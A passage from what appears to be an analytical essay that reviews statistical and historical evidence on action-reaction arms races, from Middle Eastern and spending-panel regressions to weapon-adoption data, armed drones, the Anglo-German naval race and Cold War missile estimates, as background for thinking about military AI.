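In *From War to War to War*, Rattinger (1976) also avoided using military budgets. Foreign powers gave weapons to Middle Eastern states or sold them in return for political loyalty, so spending was a poor measure of military strength. He instead counted the tanks, combat aircraft and warships of Israel, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan and Syria. He also scored each weapon's quality by multiplying its speed, combat radius and payload, using a ranking of main armament instead of payload for ships. For the later years he also counted troops. He analysed 1956–1967 and 1967–1973 separately, in case the wars at the end of each period had changed how the countries reacted.

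Many of the reactions disappeared when Rattinger corrected for autocorrelation, which occurs when an equation's errors persist from one year to the next. If an equation predicts too few tanks this year, it will probably predict too few next year. This biases the estimates because last year's arms are part of the equation. In his review of arms race statistics, Rattinger gives a formula for the simplest case, in which a country's arms depend only on its own past. If the true coefficient is b and the correlation between successive errors is r, the estimate in a large sample approaches (b + r)/(1 + rb). When both are 0.5, the estimate approaches 0.8, so ordinary regression exaggerates how much the country's arms depend on their past level. In a fuller equation, the same problem can distort the estimated reaction to a rival. More than three-quarters of Rattinger's Middle Eastern regressions had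 enough autocorrelation to need correcting.

After the corrections, the data from before 1967 still suggested a mutual race in some weapons. Israel added about 43 combat aircraft for every 100 that Egypt had added by the year before. Syria's air force responded to Israel's, Jordan's tank force responded to Israel's, and the Israeli and Arab navies responded to each other. But the data no longer suggested that Israel had reacted to Egyptian and Jordanian tanks.

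From 1967 to 1973 Israel added about 24 tanks for every 100 additional Arab tanks, while the Arab states showed no reaction except in missile boats, where Syria and Israel responded to each other. Rattinger suggests that Egypt, Syria and probably Iraq had already decided to go to war again and took whatever weapons they could get. If he is right, the lack of an Arab reaction was a sign of greater danger.

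These results are suggestive but far from solid. The equations for the earlier period use seven to nine observations, and those for the later period use four to six. One equation relates the size of Israel's army to the size of Iraq's three years earlier. It fits almost perfectly, but it estimates three numbers from four observations.

Rattinger also estimated about 1,080 equations. Even if no country had reacted to any other, we would still expect about 54 significant coefficients at the usual 5 percent level. He reports 23 equations with significant reactions, but the comparison is rough because these are the best-fitting versions and each had to pass a test of the equation as a whole. In his defense, he says he never estimated more than three nearly identical equations from the same set of data. That limits chance findings within each set, but not across the whole study.

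### No reaction, or none detected

Smith reports that most surveys, including his own with Dunne, find limited evidence for stable Richardson equations that describe how rivals' military spending or capability interact. This counts against a strong version of the action-reaction model, in which a country's military budget each year depends mainly on its rival's spending. An effect that large should usually still appear when researchers change the method or add a few years of data. But these tests could easily miss a smaller reaction, or one confined to particular weapons.

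A test that finds no significant reaction can rule out a sizeable one only if its estimate is precise. Suppose one study estimates a reaction coefficient of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.02, and another estimates 0.1 with a standard error of 0.15. Neither result is significant, but the first is evidence that any reaction is tiny, while the second is compatible with anything from −0.2 to 0.4. If the true coefficient were 0.2, a test with a standard error of 0.15 would miss it about three times in four.

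In their study of India and Pakistan, Deger and Sen estimated that India spent 0.06 units more for each extra unit that Pakistan had spent the year before. This estimate was not significant, and its standard error was about 0.7, so the true response could have been anywhere from about −1.3 to 1.4. Their estimate for Pakistan was only slightly larger, at 0.08, but it was significant because its standard error was only about 0.04. The finding that Pakistan reacted and India did not may therefore reflect only a difference in how precisely the two responses were estimated.

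Short series make this problem worse, and the series for military AI will be very short. A series of annual AI budgets starting with the Pentagon's 2018 strategy would have nine data points by 2026, about as many as Rattinger had for the years before 1967.

Inertia also makes reactions hard to detect. Smith notes that last year's arms are typically a very strong predictor of this year's, which leaves little for the rival's arms to explain. Part of a budget's inertia may come from earlier reactions, because a government that orders ships in response to a rival pays for them over many years. For example, a country might carry forward 90 percent of its previous budget each year and have a reaction coefficient of 0.02. If its rival permanently raised annual spending by $10 billion, the country's annual budget would rise by only $0.2 billion in the first year, which would be hard to distinguish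 from ordinary fluctuations, but eventually by $2 billion.

However, high inertia and the lack of a reaction in budgets do not by themselves prove bureaucratic momentum or confirm the domestic-structure explanation. Mihalka, who studied Middle Eastern combat aircraft from 1949 to 1968, found almost no Arab-Israeli reaction and attributed the build-up mainly to bureaucratic habit. Rattinger objected that Mihalka's measure of habit also captured other influences, including reactivity, and that he had combined the periods before and after the 1956 war.

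Total spending can also hide what a government buys. It includes salaries, fuel and buildings, and a government can pay for its response to a rival's new aircraft by cutting something else. In an earlier study, Rattinger found no significant interaction between Israeli and Arab military budgets for 1967–1973, but his weapon counts for the same years showed Israel reacting to Arab tanks and Syrian missile boats. Weapon counts can miss reactions too, because a state may answer tanks with anti-tank missiles. Dunne and Smith warn that research has concentrated on contests between similar forces because these are easier to estimate, although contests between unlike forces may matter more.

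They also argue that theory gives little reason to expect reactions to stay constant. If a country has a reaction coefficient of 0.4 for twenty years and zero for the next twenty, a single estimate for the whole period may come out near 0.2, which is wrong for both halves. Researchers can split the period, but this leaves fewer observations in each part and tempts them to choose the dividing year after seeing where the equation fails.

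Researchers must choose the dividing year in addition to making the choices that any test of Richardson's model requires. With only three reasonable options for each of six choices, a researcher could run 729 different tests on one pair of countries. A single result is therefore weak evidence for or against an arms race.

Better statistics may not settle whether two rivals are in an arms race. Motives distinguish a race from two simultaneous build-ups, and Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou say research on Greece and Turkey has reached a stalemate because motives are so hard to capture. Budgets show how much a government spent, but its reasons are more likely to appear in the records of the people who chose the weapons.

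## Statistical tests across many countries and weapons

A study of Greece and Turkey alone has only two budgets to analyze, with about sixty annual figures for each. A panel, which follows many countries over the same years, contains far more data and lets researchers compare the pair with other countries. If Greek and Turkish spending both rise in a year when most of the world is spending more, the cause is probably something that affects every state. A reaction between the two becomes more plausible if their spending rises while countries without armed rivals are cutting back.

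### What country fixed effects do

Most panel studies of military spending estimate some version of this equation:

m(i,t) = α(i) + β × z(i,t) + u(i,t)

Here m(i,t) is country i's military spending in year t, z(i,t) is the spending of its rivals or neighbours that year, and u(i,t) is the part of m(i,t) that the equation doesn't explain. β is a reaction coefficient, like Richardson's k, but averaged over all the countries in the panel. α(i) is the country's fixed effect, which covers whatever stays the same about that country throughout the period, such as its location.

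An invented example shows why α(i) matters. One country always spends 5 percent of its national income on defence, and its neighbours spend about $10 billion a year. Another always spends 1 percent, and its neighbours spend about $2 billion. Neither country is reacting if its share stays the same when its neighbours' budgets rise and fall, yet comparing the two suggests that countries arm more when their neighbours do. Fixed effects prevent this mistake by subtracting each country's average from its own figures. β then depends only on whether a country spends more than usual when its neighbours spend more than usual. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2008), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, point out that comparing countries with each other and comparing each country with itself over time can give answers with opposite signs.

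Fixed effects also remove lasting influences that may be important. If a country was rich throughout the period, its wealth becomes part of α(i), so researchers cannot tell from the estimate whether wealth affected its arming. Fixed effects also do not account for causes that change over time and affect several countries at once. Researchers can add a constant for each year to remove worldwide changes such as the end of the Cold War, but if a rise in the oil price enriched neighbouring exporters and they all bought more weapons, they could still appear to be reacting to each other.

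### Rivals' budgets and neighbours' budgets

Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith studied 136 countries from 1988 to 2003. For each country they added up the military spending of its rivals, which they identified from databases of conflicts. They also added up the spending of a wider "security web" for 103 countries, a group that leaves out most members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact. A country's web includes its rivals, other neighbours, regional powers and sometimes a distant enemy, as South Africa was for Cuba during the war in Angola.

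Rivals' spending had almost no effect on a country's military burden, the share of national income it spent on defence. When rivals spent 10 percent more, the burden was less than 0.1 percent higher. The estimate was not statistically significant, but it was precise enough to make an increase of more than about 0.2 percent unlikely, so it is more informative than most of the null results for single pairs of countries. However, Dunne and colleagues set rivals' spending to zero for countries without a rival, so gaining or losing a rival changed the variable far more than an ordinary budget increase would. A few such cases may have strongly influenced the estimate.

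A 10 percent rise in the security web's spending was associated with a burden about 1.2 percent higher, enough to take a country from 2 percent of national income to 2.02 percent. Governments showed no clear extra response to rivals beyond their response to the web as a whole, but rivals belong to the web, so this doesn't mean that governments ignored them. War had a much larger effect. A one-point increase on a 0-to-4 scale of war was associated with about the same increase in the burden as a tripling of the web's spending.

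When Dunne and his co-authors added last year's burden to the equation to allow for inertia, the effect of the web shrank. The same 10 percent rise was then associated with a burden only 0.2 percent higher in the first year and 0.5 percent higher in the long run. This estimate also has a problem, because fixed effects understate inertia when a panel covers few years.

The averages also hide large differences between countries. Among the 34 poorest countries, burdens rose significantly with the spending of both rivals and the wider web, whereas the richest 33 showed no response to rivals. The researchers then estimated a separate reaction coefficient for each of the 35 countries that had rivals. Eight countries, including Turkey and Sudan, spent significantly more when their rivals did, and five, including Pakistan and Iran, spent significantly less. Greece, India and Israel showed no significant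 response. Chance alone should produce about two significant results out of 35, so the variation may well be real. But each country contributed at most sixteen observations, too few to judge any one of them reliably.

Earlier work by Dunne and Perlo-Freeman, using a different data source, had found a robust response to rivals. The choice of data can matter this much because the figures are poor. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues warn in *Measuring Arms* (2025) that missing values and measurement error in military spending data threaten the validity of existing findings.

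Jakobsen and Halvorsen (2018), in *The Durability of the Security Dilemma*, found more support for the action-reaction model. They compared annual changes in military spending in 150 countries from 1988 to 2014 with a weighted average of the changes among each country's neighbours. States tended to adjust their budgets in line with their neighbours', in "virtuous" cycles of restraint as well as "vicious" cycles of arming. They conclude that action and reaction are still key mechanisms in international politics.

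Both studies found that neighbours' spending moves together, but they explain it differently. Jakobsen and Halvorsen interpret it as states reacting to each other. Dunne and his co-authors suggest that states may be copying their neighbours' latest equipment without feeling threatened by it, or responding to the same regional danger. The Iraq crises of 1990–91 and 2002–03 are an example of such a danger in their own data. During those crises, military burdens in twelve nearby countries were about 16 percent higher than the rest of their equation predicts. A measure that combines friendly and hostile neighbours cannot distinguish these explanations. Jakobsen and Halvorsen's results were also strongest for the last five or six years of their data, when the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis and then the Arab uprisings affected whole regions at once.

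Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012), in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, measured the threat each country faced, using a panel of 165 countries from 1950 to 2000. They first estimated the probability that each pair of countries would have a fatal military dispute, then combined these probabilities into each country's annual chance of being in one. Their working paper, *The Effects of the Security Environment on Military Expenditures*, explains the method. A one-percentage-point increase in a country's annual chance of a fatal dispute was associated with about 3 percent more military spending.

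This is good evidence that governments arm when war looks more likely, which is a broader claim than the action-reaction model makes. A government may fear a rival because of the rival's territorial claims or past behaviour, whatever weapons it has bought lately. In Richardson's equations, that fear belongs in the grievance term, g, rather than in the reaction coefficient. A rival that buys fewer weapons but keeps its territorial claims may therefore not reassure anyone.

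### When states adopt new weapons

Armed forces can start using AI without any rise in the defence budget, so the dates when states adopted earlier weapons are a closer comparison than defence spending. Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression*, collected these dates for the Correlates of War project, a long-running collection of data on states and their conflicts. They used about 500 sources to record when each state first used each of 29 technologies between 1816 and 2023, from flintlock muskets to armed drones, excluding experimental prototypes. For example, France was the first country to adopt recoilless artillery, in 1898, and Germany followed in 1904, so Germany's adoption lag was six years.

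Hariri and Wingender then asked which characteristics went with shorter lags. They left out muskets and field guns, which were already widespread in 1816, and armed drones and the newest fighter jets, which are still spreading. Every estimate includes a fixed effect for each technology, so it compares countries' speed in adopting the same weapon. The numbers below show how many years sooner a state adopted a weapon if it had the characteristic:

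| Characteristic | Considered alone | Alongside the other four | With country fixed effects as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour adopted the weapon within ten years of its introduction | 7.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| The state fought an interstate war within those ten years | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Material capabilities above the world median | 7.3 | 4.7 | 1.1 (not significant) |
| Income per person above the world median | 6.3 | 4.5 | −0.3 (not significant) |
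| Democracy | 4.5 | 1.3 (not significant) | −0.2 (not significant) |

The last column is based on 1,038 country-technology pairs. These figures come from a May 2025 draft. The published version, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), covers 31 technologies, including ballistic missiles, so its estimates may differ.

An effect of 3.2 years is substantial, given that the countries at the technological frontier had average lags of five to ten years. Hariri and Wingender conclude that war and better-armed neighbours appear to be the main short-run determinants of adoption. It is easier to accept that both matter than that they are the main determinants. As Hariri and Wingender acknowledge, capabilities and income lose significance largely because countries' rankings change little over time, so the country fixed effects absorb most of their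 influence. The estimate for capabilities is also too imprecise to rule out anything from adoption about a year later to adoption more than three years sooner, which would match the estimate for neighbours.

The technology fixed effects also limit what the regression can show about the technological imperative. If a weapon becomes so cheap and effective that every state adopts it within a few years, its fixed effect captures that speed, and the regression explains only why some states adopted it before others. The regression also leaves out states that never adopted the weapon, so it cannot show whether a neighbour's adoption affects a state's decision to adopt at all.

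### What the neighbour effect could mean

Hariri and Wingender consider their results consistent with the security dilemma, because a state cannot ignore the risk that a neighbour will use its new weapons offensively, even if the neighbour bought them for defence or domestic reasons. Their data on 103 wars between 1816 and 2007 show why a state might worry. States that started a war with more advanced arms than their opponent won 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for those with less advanced arms.

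But their measure of a neighbour's adoption doesn't require the neighbour to adopt first. Germany adopted recoilless artillery in 1904, within ten years of the weapon's introduction, so France counts as having an adopting neighbour. France had adopted it six years earlier, in the year it was introduced. Its early adoption therefore helps to produce the neighbour effect, even though France could not have been reacting to Germany's adoption. The measure of war has the same weakness, since a state that adopted a weapon in the second year after its introduction and went to war in the ninth counts as a state at war.

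The measure also does not distinguish enemies from allies. Allies often want the same equipment so that they can fight together, and they often buy it from the same supplier. Both were true of armed drones in western Europe. According to Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025), the United States supplied armed drones to Britain in 2007 and France in 2019, and Spain, Italy and the Netherlands have since armed their own American-supplied drones. A regression that treated armed drones like the older weapons could count several of these purchases as responses to a neighbour, although none of these countries was arming against another.

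Neighbours may also be reacting to a threat from the same third country rather than to each other. Or they may all learn at once that a weapon works. Prussia's breech-loading rifle fired three to five times as fast as a muzzle-loader, and soldiers could reload it lying down, but only a few of Prussia's allies had copied it before Prussia defeated Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. Those victories showed other states what the rifle could do, and by 1870 only a few states in the world were without a breech-loader. Many of the new adopters were nowhere near Prussia, so a threat from next door cannot explain most of this spread.

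In the spending panels, Dunne and his co-authors separated rivals from other neighbours and found no significant extra response to rivals, which gives some reason to doubt that the neighbour effect is mainly about hostility. A similar test on adoption dates would show whether a state becomes more likely to adopt a weapon after a rival does, and whether a rival's adoption has more effect than an ally's. If an ally's adoption had just as much effect, the security dilemma would be a poor explanation.

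### Armed drones

Event-history analysis can test the order of events. For each year in which a country still lacks a weapon, it estimates what made the country more likely to acquire it that year. It also includes countries that never acquired the weapon. Scholars have used this approach to study armed drones, which resemble military AI in some ways and increasingly depend on it.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) found in *Droning On* that countries facing security threats, including territorial disputes and terrorism, were more likely to seek drones. Democracies and autocracies were also more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes, and technological capacity strongly predicted which states would obtain the most sophisticated drones. Even the finding on threats offers limited support for the action-reaction model, because a territorial dispute gives a government a reason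 to want drones whether or not the other side has them, and a government that buys drones to use against terrorists is not responding to a rival state's arms.

Supply then changed the pattern. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) reports that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, but another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, according to an account of the same research by the trade news site DroneXL (2020). The United States had restricted its exports under a 1987 agreement on missile technology. China said it followed the agreement's guidelines, but it was not a formal member and was freer to choose its customers.

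Nine of China's eleven customers were not democracies. According to the longer text of the essay, which the magazine Majalla republished, nondemocracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in those years. DroneXL gives the figure as four times. The two figures may come from different comparisons, but with only 18 acquisitions, either ratio is sensitive to how a few buyers are classified. For example, if there were equal numbers of democracies and nondemocracies, and nondemocracies made 16 of the 18 acquisitions, the ratio would be eight. Reclassifying two of those buyers as democracies would reduce it to 3.5.

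Whatever the exact ratio, rivalry alone cannot easily explain why so many countries acquired armed drones after 2011. China had entered the market as a seller, whereas rivalries did not become several times more intense that year. China's exports later declined as Turkey took over much of the market, and armed drones kept spreading. Drone Wars UK counts more than forty states that operate large armed drones, 22 of which have acquired them since the start of 2021. The CNAS (2024) dataset of drone transfers, from the think tank where Scharre works, also links the dramatic increase in proliferation to Iran, China and Turkey becoming suppliers.

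Many of the buyers also had uses for drones that did not involve a rival state. Drone Wars UK found that 15 countries had carried out strikes with large armed drones inside their own borders, more than had struck targets in other states. A government that buys drones to fight insurgents may still frighten its neighbours, who may then buy drones themselves, but the first purchase would have a domestic cause.

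Supply and reaction can also work together. A government may want drones because its rival has them, but be unable to get them until someone will sell them. It would then buy soon after the seller arrived and long after its rival bought, so a test for quick responses would miss the reaction. China's entry could help to solve this problem because it made drones much easier to obtain for some countries than for others, which resembles the outside influence that Canen and Ramsay's method requires. If a country's rival gained access to Chinese drones while the country's own access stayed the same, and the country then sped up its programme, that would be fairly strong evidence of a reaction. The researcher would still have to rule out the possibility that China chose its customers because of the same rivalries.

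### Why adoption can reveal a reaction that budgets hide

If a government funds its response to a rival by cutting something else, its total budget may not change, but researchers can still see when it adopts the new weapon. Adoption dates are even more useful for studying AI software, which may cost a small fraction of what a ship or a fighter squadron does.

Inertia also hides adoption less than it does changes in spending, because an army that starts to adopt a new weapon often replaces the old one quickly. Russia adopted a new magazine rifle in 1891 and made two million within five years, enough for all its soldiers. The first year of use is therefore a good guide to when an army's equipment changed.

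Measurement error widens the difference. Random errors in a rival's recorded spending push the estimated reaction towards zero. If half of the variation in the recorded figures were error, a true reaction coefficient of 0.2 would be estimated at about 0.1. Fixed effects can make this worse, because they discard the large, lasting differences between countries and keep the smaller yearly changes, where errors make up a larger share. Historians usually know to within a few years when an army adopted a weapon. For 95.5 percent of their state-technology pairs, Hariri and Wingender know the exact year of adoption, or know that adoption came before their data begin or had not happened by the time the data end.

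These are good reasons to prefer adoption data, but they don't fully explain why the adoption study seems to support the action-reaction model more than the spending panels do. Much of the contrast disappears when both are limited to the effect of neighbours. Countries spend more when their neighbours spend more, and they adopt sooner when their neighbours adopt. The clearest null result in the spending panels appears when researchers examine rivals separately, which Hariri and Wingender did not do.

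Like weapon counts, adoption data can miss cases where a state responds to a rival with a different kind of weapon. The date a state first used a weapon also doesn't show how many it bought or whether it bought more because its rival did.

The adoption of military AI would be harder to date than that of any weapon in the Correlates of War data, because its use can spread through an army so gradually that no year is obviously the first. The data cover only equipment explicitly designed to kill and exclude supporting technology such as radar. The neighbour effect covers only states that share a land border or lie within 24 miles of each other by sea. This excludes the most important rivalry in military AI, between the United States and China, so the figure of 3.2 years is not an estimate of how either responds to the other.

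## Historical studies of weapons decisions

Historians judge whether a state armed in reaction to its rival by asking what its decision-makers knew about the rival, when they learned it, and whether that knowledge led to the decision. If a navy ordered eight battleships in March and first heard of its rival's new ships in June, the order was not a reaction to them. If the news arrived in January, the historian still has to check whether the navy was already planning to order eight.

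Close attention to a rival's weapons is weak evidence of an arms race by itself. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, describes the United States and the Soviet Union as "almost desperately attentive" to each other's weapons programmes. Yet he accepts the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's point that calling their relationship an arms race misleads as much as it informs. Public statements are also weak evidence, since officials may exaggerate a threat or hide a planned challenge. Historians therefore rely heavily on papers that governments kept secret at the time.

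### The Anglo-German naval race

In 1889 Britain adopted the two-power standard, an explicit rule that its fleet had to be as large as the next two largest combined. At first those were the French and Russian fleets. If either added a battleship, Britain needed one more. Smith cites the rule as a historical example of the reactions in Richardson's equations.

Germany began its challenge with navy laws in 1898 and 1900, which committed it to building a large fleet over many years. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Navy Office, wanted two German battleships for every three British ones. His plan assumed that Britain's ability to react had a limit. Seligmann (2016), in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage*, explains that Tirpitz thought Britain would need at least 90 battleships to be certain of defeating 60 German ones, and believed it could neither pay for that many nor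 find the crews.

In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so powerful that it made existing ones obsolete, including Britain's own. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, by the historian Dirk Bönker (1914-1918-online, 2015), describes what followed. Germany adopted the new type of ship in its navy law of 1906, which set a rate of three large ships a year, and raised the rate to four in its law of 1908. In 1909 many people in Britain suspected that Germany was secretly building even faster, and the British government responded with a massive construction programme.

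British battleship building just before the First World War is an unusually clear case of reaction, because ministers openly tied their orders to Germany's. In 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that Britain would have 60 percent more dreadnoughts than Germany's existing law provided for, and would build two for every ship Germany added beyond that. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers built or under construction, and Germany had 26.

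Historians disagree about when the Anglo-German naval race began and how much of British policy it explains. Some revisionists argue that France and Russia worried the British navy more than Germany did, and that the navy used public alarm about Germany to get more money. Bönker agrees that other threats drove British policy until well after 1906, but says that German shipbuilding became a primary concern by 1908. Seligmann rejects the revisionist argument. He points out that British naval intelligence was assessing the German danger from the start of the century, and that Russia lost its fleet in the war with Japan in 1904–5. He adds that all 32 dreadnought battleships Britain had ordered by August 1914 were stationed facing Germany.

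The ships' locations in 1914 are good evidence of what Britain feared that year, but weaker evidence of why it designed the Dreadnought nine years earlier. Intelligence reports show that the navy knew of the danger, but not that its orders were a response to it. The archives have not settled the matter either. *Righting the Scholarship* (2015) reviews four historians who reached conflicting conclusions about the origins of the battle cruiser.

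The German naval programme fits the action-reaction model less well. Germany began it as a bid to become a world power, and the emperor, much of the educated middle class and a broad range of politicians supported it. Arms makers benefited too, but they do not seem to have been in charge. *Krupp and the Imperial German Navy, 1898-1914* (Epkenhans, 2000) reassessed the notorious alliance between Tirpitz and the steel and arms company Krupp, and concluded that politics and military officials defined the race.

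Domestic interests made the race hard to stop in both countries once it was under way. Bönker notes that cuts would have hurt shipbuilders and their suppliers, and that parties, newspapers and popular navy leagues had turned the fleet into a symbol of national strength. Tirpitz blocked every attempt at an agreement with Britain, including the 1912 Berlin talks with the British war minister, Richard Haldane. German navy leaders struggled to admit defeat until 1914, although clear-headed observers had seen almost from the start that Germany could not win.

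Even in the strongest historical case, Britain and Germany acted differently and for different reasons. In Richardson's terms, Britain had a high reaction coefficient after 1908. Germany had a large grievance and reacted less strongly, responding to the quality of British ships as well as their number. *The Race with No Finish Line* (Skold, 2023) also treats the contest as asymmetric, with one state defending a dominant position and the other concentrating limited resources on taking it.

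### The bomber and missile gaps

In the 1950s the United States twice reacted to Soviet forces that the Soviet Union did not have. At an air show near Moscow in 1955, American observers saw what looked like a large fleet of new long-range bombers, probably because the same aircraft flew past more than once. Intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds, and Congress gave the US Air Force extra money. Photographs from U-2 spy planes later showed that the fleet did not exist.

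Fears of a missile gap grew after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957. American officials expected the Soviet Union to deploy intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) much faster than the United States, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them to think so. By autumn 1961 the US government knew that the Soviet Union had only a few ICBMs.

Wohlstetter gives a fuller account of the error in a 1976 essay, reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009). The United States overestimated the number of Soviet ICBMs but underestimated the number of shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe by roughly the same amount. American officials had wrongly assumed that the United States was the Soviet Union's first concern. As The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) explains, the German invasion of 1941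 had left Soviet leaders afraid of a rearmed Germany, while the Americans feared a "nuclear Pearl Harbor", so the two countries were to some extent preparing for different wars.

The gaps show that a state can react to an action its rival never took. A statistical test that compared American missiles with the real number of Soviet ones would miss this, because the American build-up would not look like a reaction. But the missile gap cannot explain the whole build-up. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs, most of them after it had discovered that it had overestimated the number of Soviet missiles.

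### Wohlstetter's challenge

Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, concluded from the missile gap that planners prepare for the worst plausible case, so each side builds more than it needs and alarms the other. By the early 1970s many American scientists and arms control advocates held some version of this view. Wohlstetter attacked it in a 1974 article, "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?", and expanded his figures in the 1976 essay.

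He first checked whether the United States had exaggerated. He compared what the Soviet Union deployed with the long-term forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that US defence secretaries gave Congress between 1962 and 1972. The middle of the forecast range was too high in only 2 of 51 cases, and even the top of the range reached the true figure in only 9.

Wohlstetter showed that the improvement critics saw in the forecasts over time depended on how they measured the error. Suppose a rival starts with no missiles and adds 100 every year, while a forecaster always predicts it will add 10. In the first year, the forecast total is 10 percent of the true total (10 out of 100). In the tenth year, it is 91 percent (910 out of 1,000) because it includes the 900 missiles already in place, even though the forecaster still predicts only a tenth of the new ones. When Wohlstetter looked only at missile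 silos that the Soviet Union had not yet started to build, the forecasts averaged about a third of the true number and got worse over time.

He also argued that a country cannot be racing if its effort is shrinking. On several measures, American strategic forces (those meant for nuclear war between the superpowers, including defences) had peaked years before:

| Measure | Peak | Later level |
|---|---|---|
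| Annual budget, in 1976 dollars | $32.6 billion (1952) | $7.7 billion (1976) |
| Total explosive power of warheads | 2.5 times the 1972 level | 1972 level |
| Number of warheads, including those for defence | About 1.3 times the 1972 level (1964) | 1972 level |
| Area the warheads could destroy | Nearly twice the 1972 level (around 1960) | 1972 level |
| Air defence aircraft and missiles | More than 8,000 (1959) | Less than a seventh as many (1972) |

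These figures refute the claim that American spending was spiralling upwards. The size of the fall is less certain because the budget excludes overheads such as intelligence and communications. By one method of sharing these out, the 1962 budget was only about twice that of 1976. The number of offensive warheads grew by about half between 1958–60 and 1972, although their average explosive power fell by more than three-quarters.

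The 51 forecasts Wohlstetter examined are strong evidence against habitual exaggeration in the 1960s, but they are not all independent. Many came from the same officials, who had assumed for years that the Soviet Union wanted only enough missiles to destroy some American cities. Later estimates did not keep to this pattern. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) notes that some intelligence projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. According to the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2008), the article concludes that the United States seriously overestimated what Soviet ICBMs could do in the 1970s.

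Whether a state exaggerates a threat is a separate question from whether it reacts to it. A government can respond to an accurate estimate, or even to one that is too low. It can also overestimate a threat and do nothing, as Wohlstetter pointed out, because a large enough threat may make any response seem futile. A falling budget does not rule out a reaction either. American spending fell even though the United States shifted from bombs dropped by aircraft to missiles, a change that Wohlstetter wrote was "in the first instance basically a response" to Soviet air defences.

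### Missile defence, multiple warheads and restraint

The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, has revived Wohlstetter's case in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021), which examines eight turning points in American nuclear policy since the late 1960s. It concludes that the United States was never the main cause of an arms race and that rivals did not reciprocate its restraint. If correct, this would matter for proposals to slow down military AI.

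The study openly defends American nuclear modernisation and missile defence against critics who say they will provoke Russia and China. Trachtenberg was a senior Pentagon official in the first Trump administration, which carried out part of that modernisation, and Payne had also held senior Pentagon posts. All 14 people they and Dodge interviewed were former American officials. This doesn't make the study wrong, but such officials can explain Washington's decisions better than Moscow's.

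Its most important example is missile defence. In the 1960s the United States was developing Nike-X, a system for shooting down incoming missiles. McNamara expected the Soviet Union to respond by adding missiles, which would cancel out the defence at lower cost. Largely for this reason, the United States gave up on defending the whole country, and in 1972 it signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each side to two defensive sites. They reduced the limit to one site each in 1974. The only American site, in North Dakota, operated from October 1975 to February 1976, when Congress ended its funding.

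Soviet offensive forces kept growing. By the mid-1970s, the United States had finished equipping its Minuteman III missiles with multiple warheads, giving its ICBM force about 2,200 warheads. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* reports that the Soviet Union first deployed an ICBM with multiple warheads in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year. Trachtenberg and colleagues argue that the ABM Treaty helped make this growth possible by letting the Soviet Union spend on missiles what it would otherwise have spent on defence. They quote Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who said of the Soviet Union that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

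This is good evidence against the hope that American restraint would stop the Soviet build-up, but restraint may still have slowed it. To find out, we would need to know how many warheads the Soviet Union would have added each year if the United States had built a large missile defence. If it would have added 800, restraint prevented 300 of them. Brown compares the Soviet Union before and after American cuts, but the useful comparison is with what it would have done without them.

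The history of multiple warheads is mixed evidence for an action-reaction arms race. American planners wanted them partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences and partly to hit more targets. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty removed most of the need to overwhelm defences, but the United States kept deploying the warheads. The Soviet Union began deploying its own four years after the first American deployment. It may have been reacting or developing the same technology more slowly.

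The institute's study also includes an example from before the First World War. In 1905 Britain built four large warships to Germany's two, then cut its programme in 1906 and 1907 while Germany increased its own. Trachtenberg and colleagues see this as unreciprocated restraint. But Britain had just launched the Dreadnought, so it was building fewer but far more powerful ships. Another 1914-1918-online article dates the real race from that launch. The German increase can therefore be seen as a response to either British restraint or a British challenge.

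Much of the study is compatible with the action-reaction model, because it argues against the narrower claim that the United States led the process. The model does not require the United States to have moved first. The study accepts that the two sides influenced each other. It attributes the 1974 American plans for limited nuclear strikes to the growth of Soviet forces, and says that the United States sent new missiles to Europe in the 1980s in response to Soviet SS-20s.

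Two earlier studies that Trachtenberg and colleagues quote to support their case found more reaction than the quotations might suggest. In an official history completed for the Pentagon in 1981, Ernest May, John Steinbruner and Thomas Wolfe found "complex patterns of mutual influence" between American and Soviet forces. They concluded that neither side had armed only in direct and immediate reaction to the other, but were just as sceptical of explanations based on "inexorable Soviet designs" or the momentum of technology.

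John Hines, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull found in a 1995 study for the Pentagon that the Soviet Union responded to American advances in the quality of weapons. The number of weapons it built depended mainly on its defence industry's need for steady production. This could explain why Soviet numbers kept rising whatever the United States did, and why comparing budgets or missile totals would miss the Soviet response.

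### Senghaas and the history of single weapons

Senghaas went further than Hines and his colleagues. He rejected the action-reaction model based on research into individual weapons, and Smith quotes him as saying that armament is "inner-directed", meaning that it follows the self-centred needs of a country's own weapons policy.

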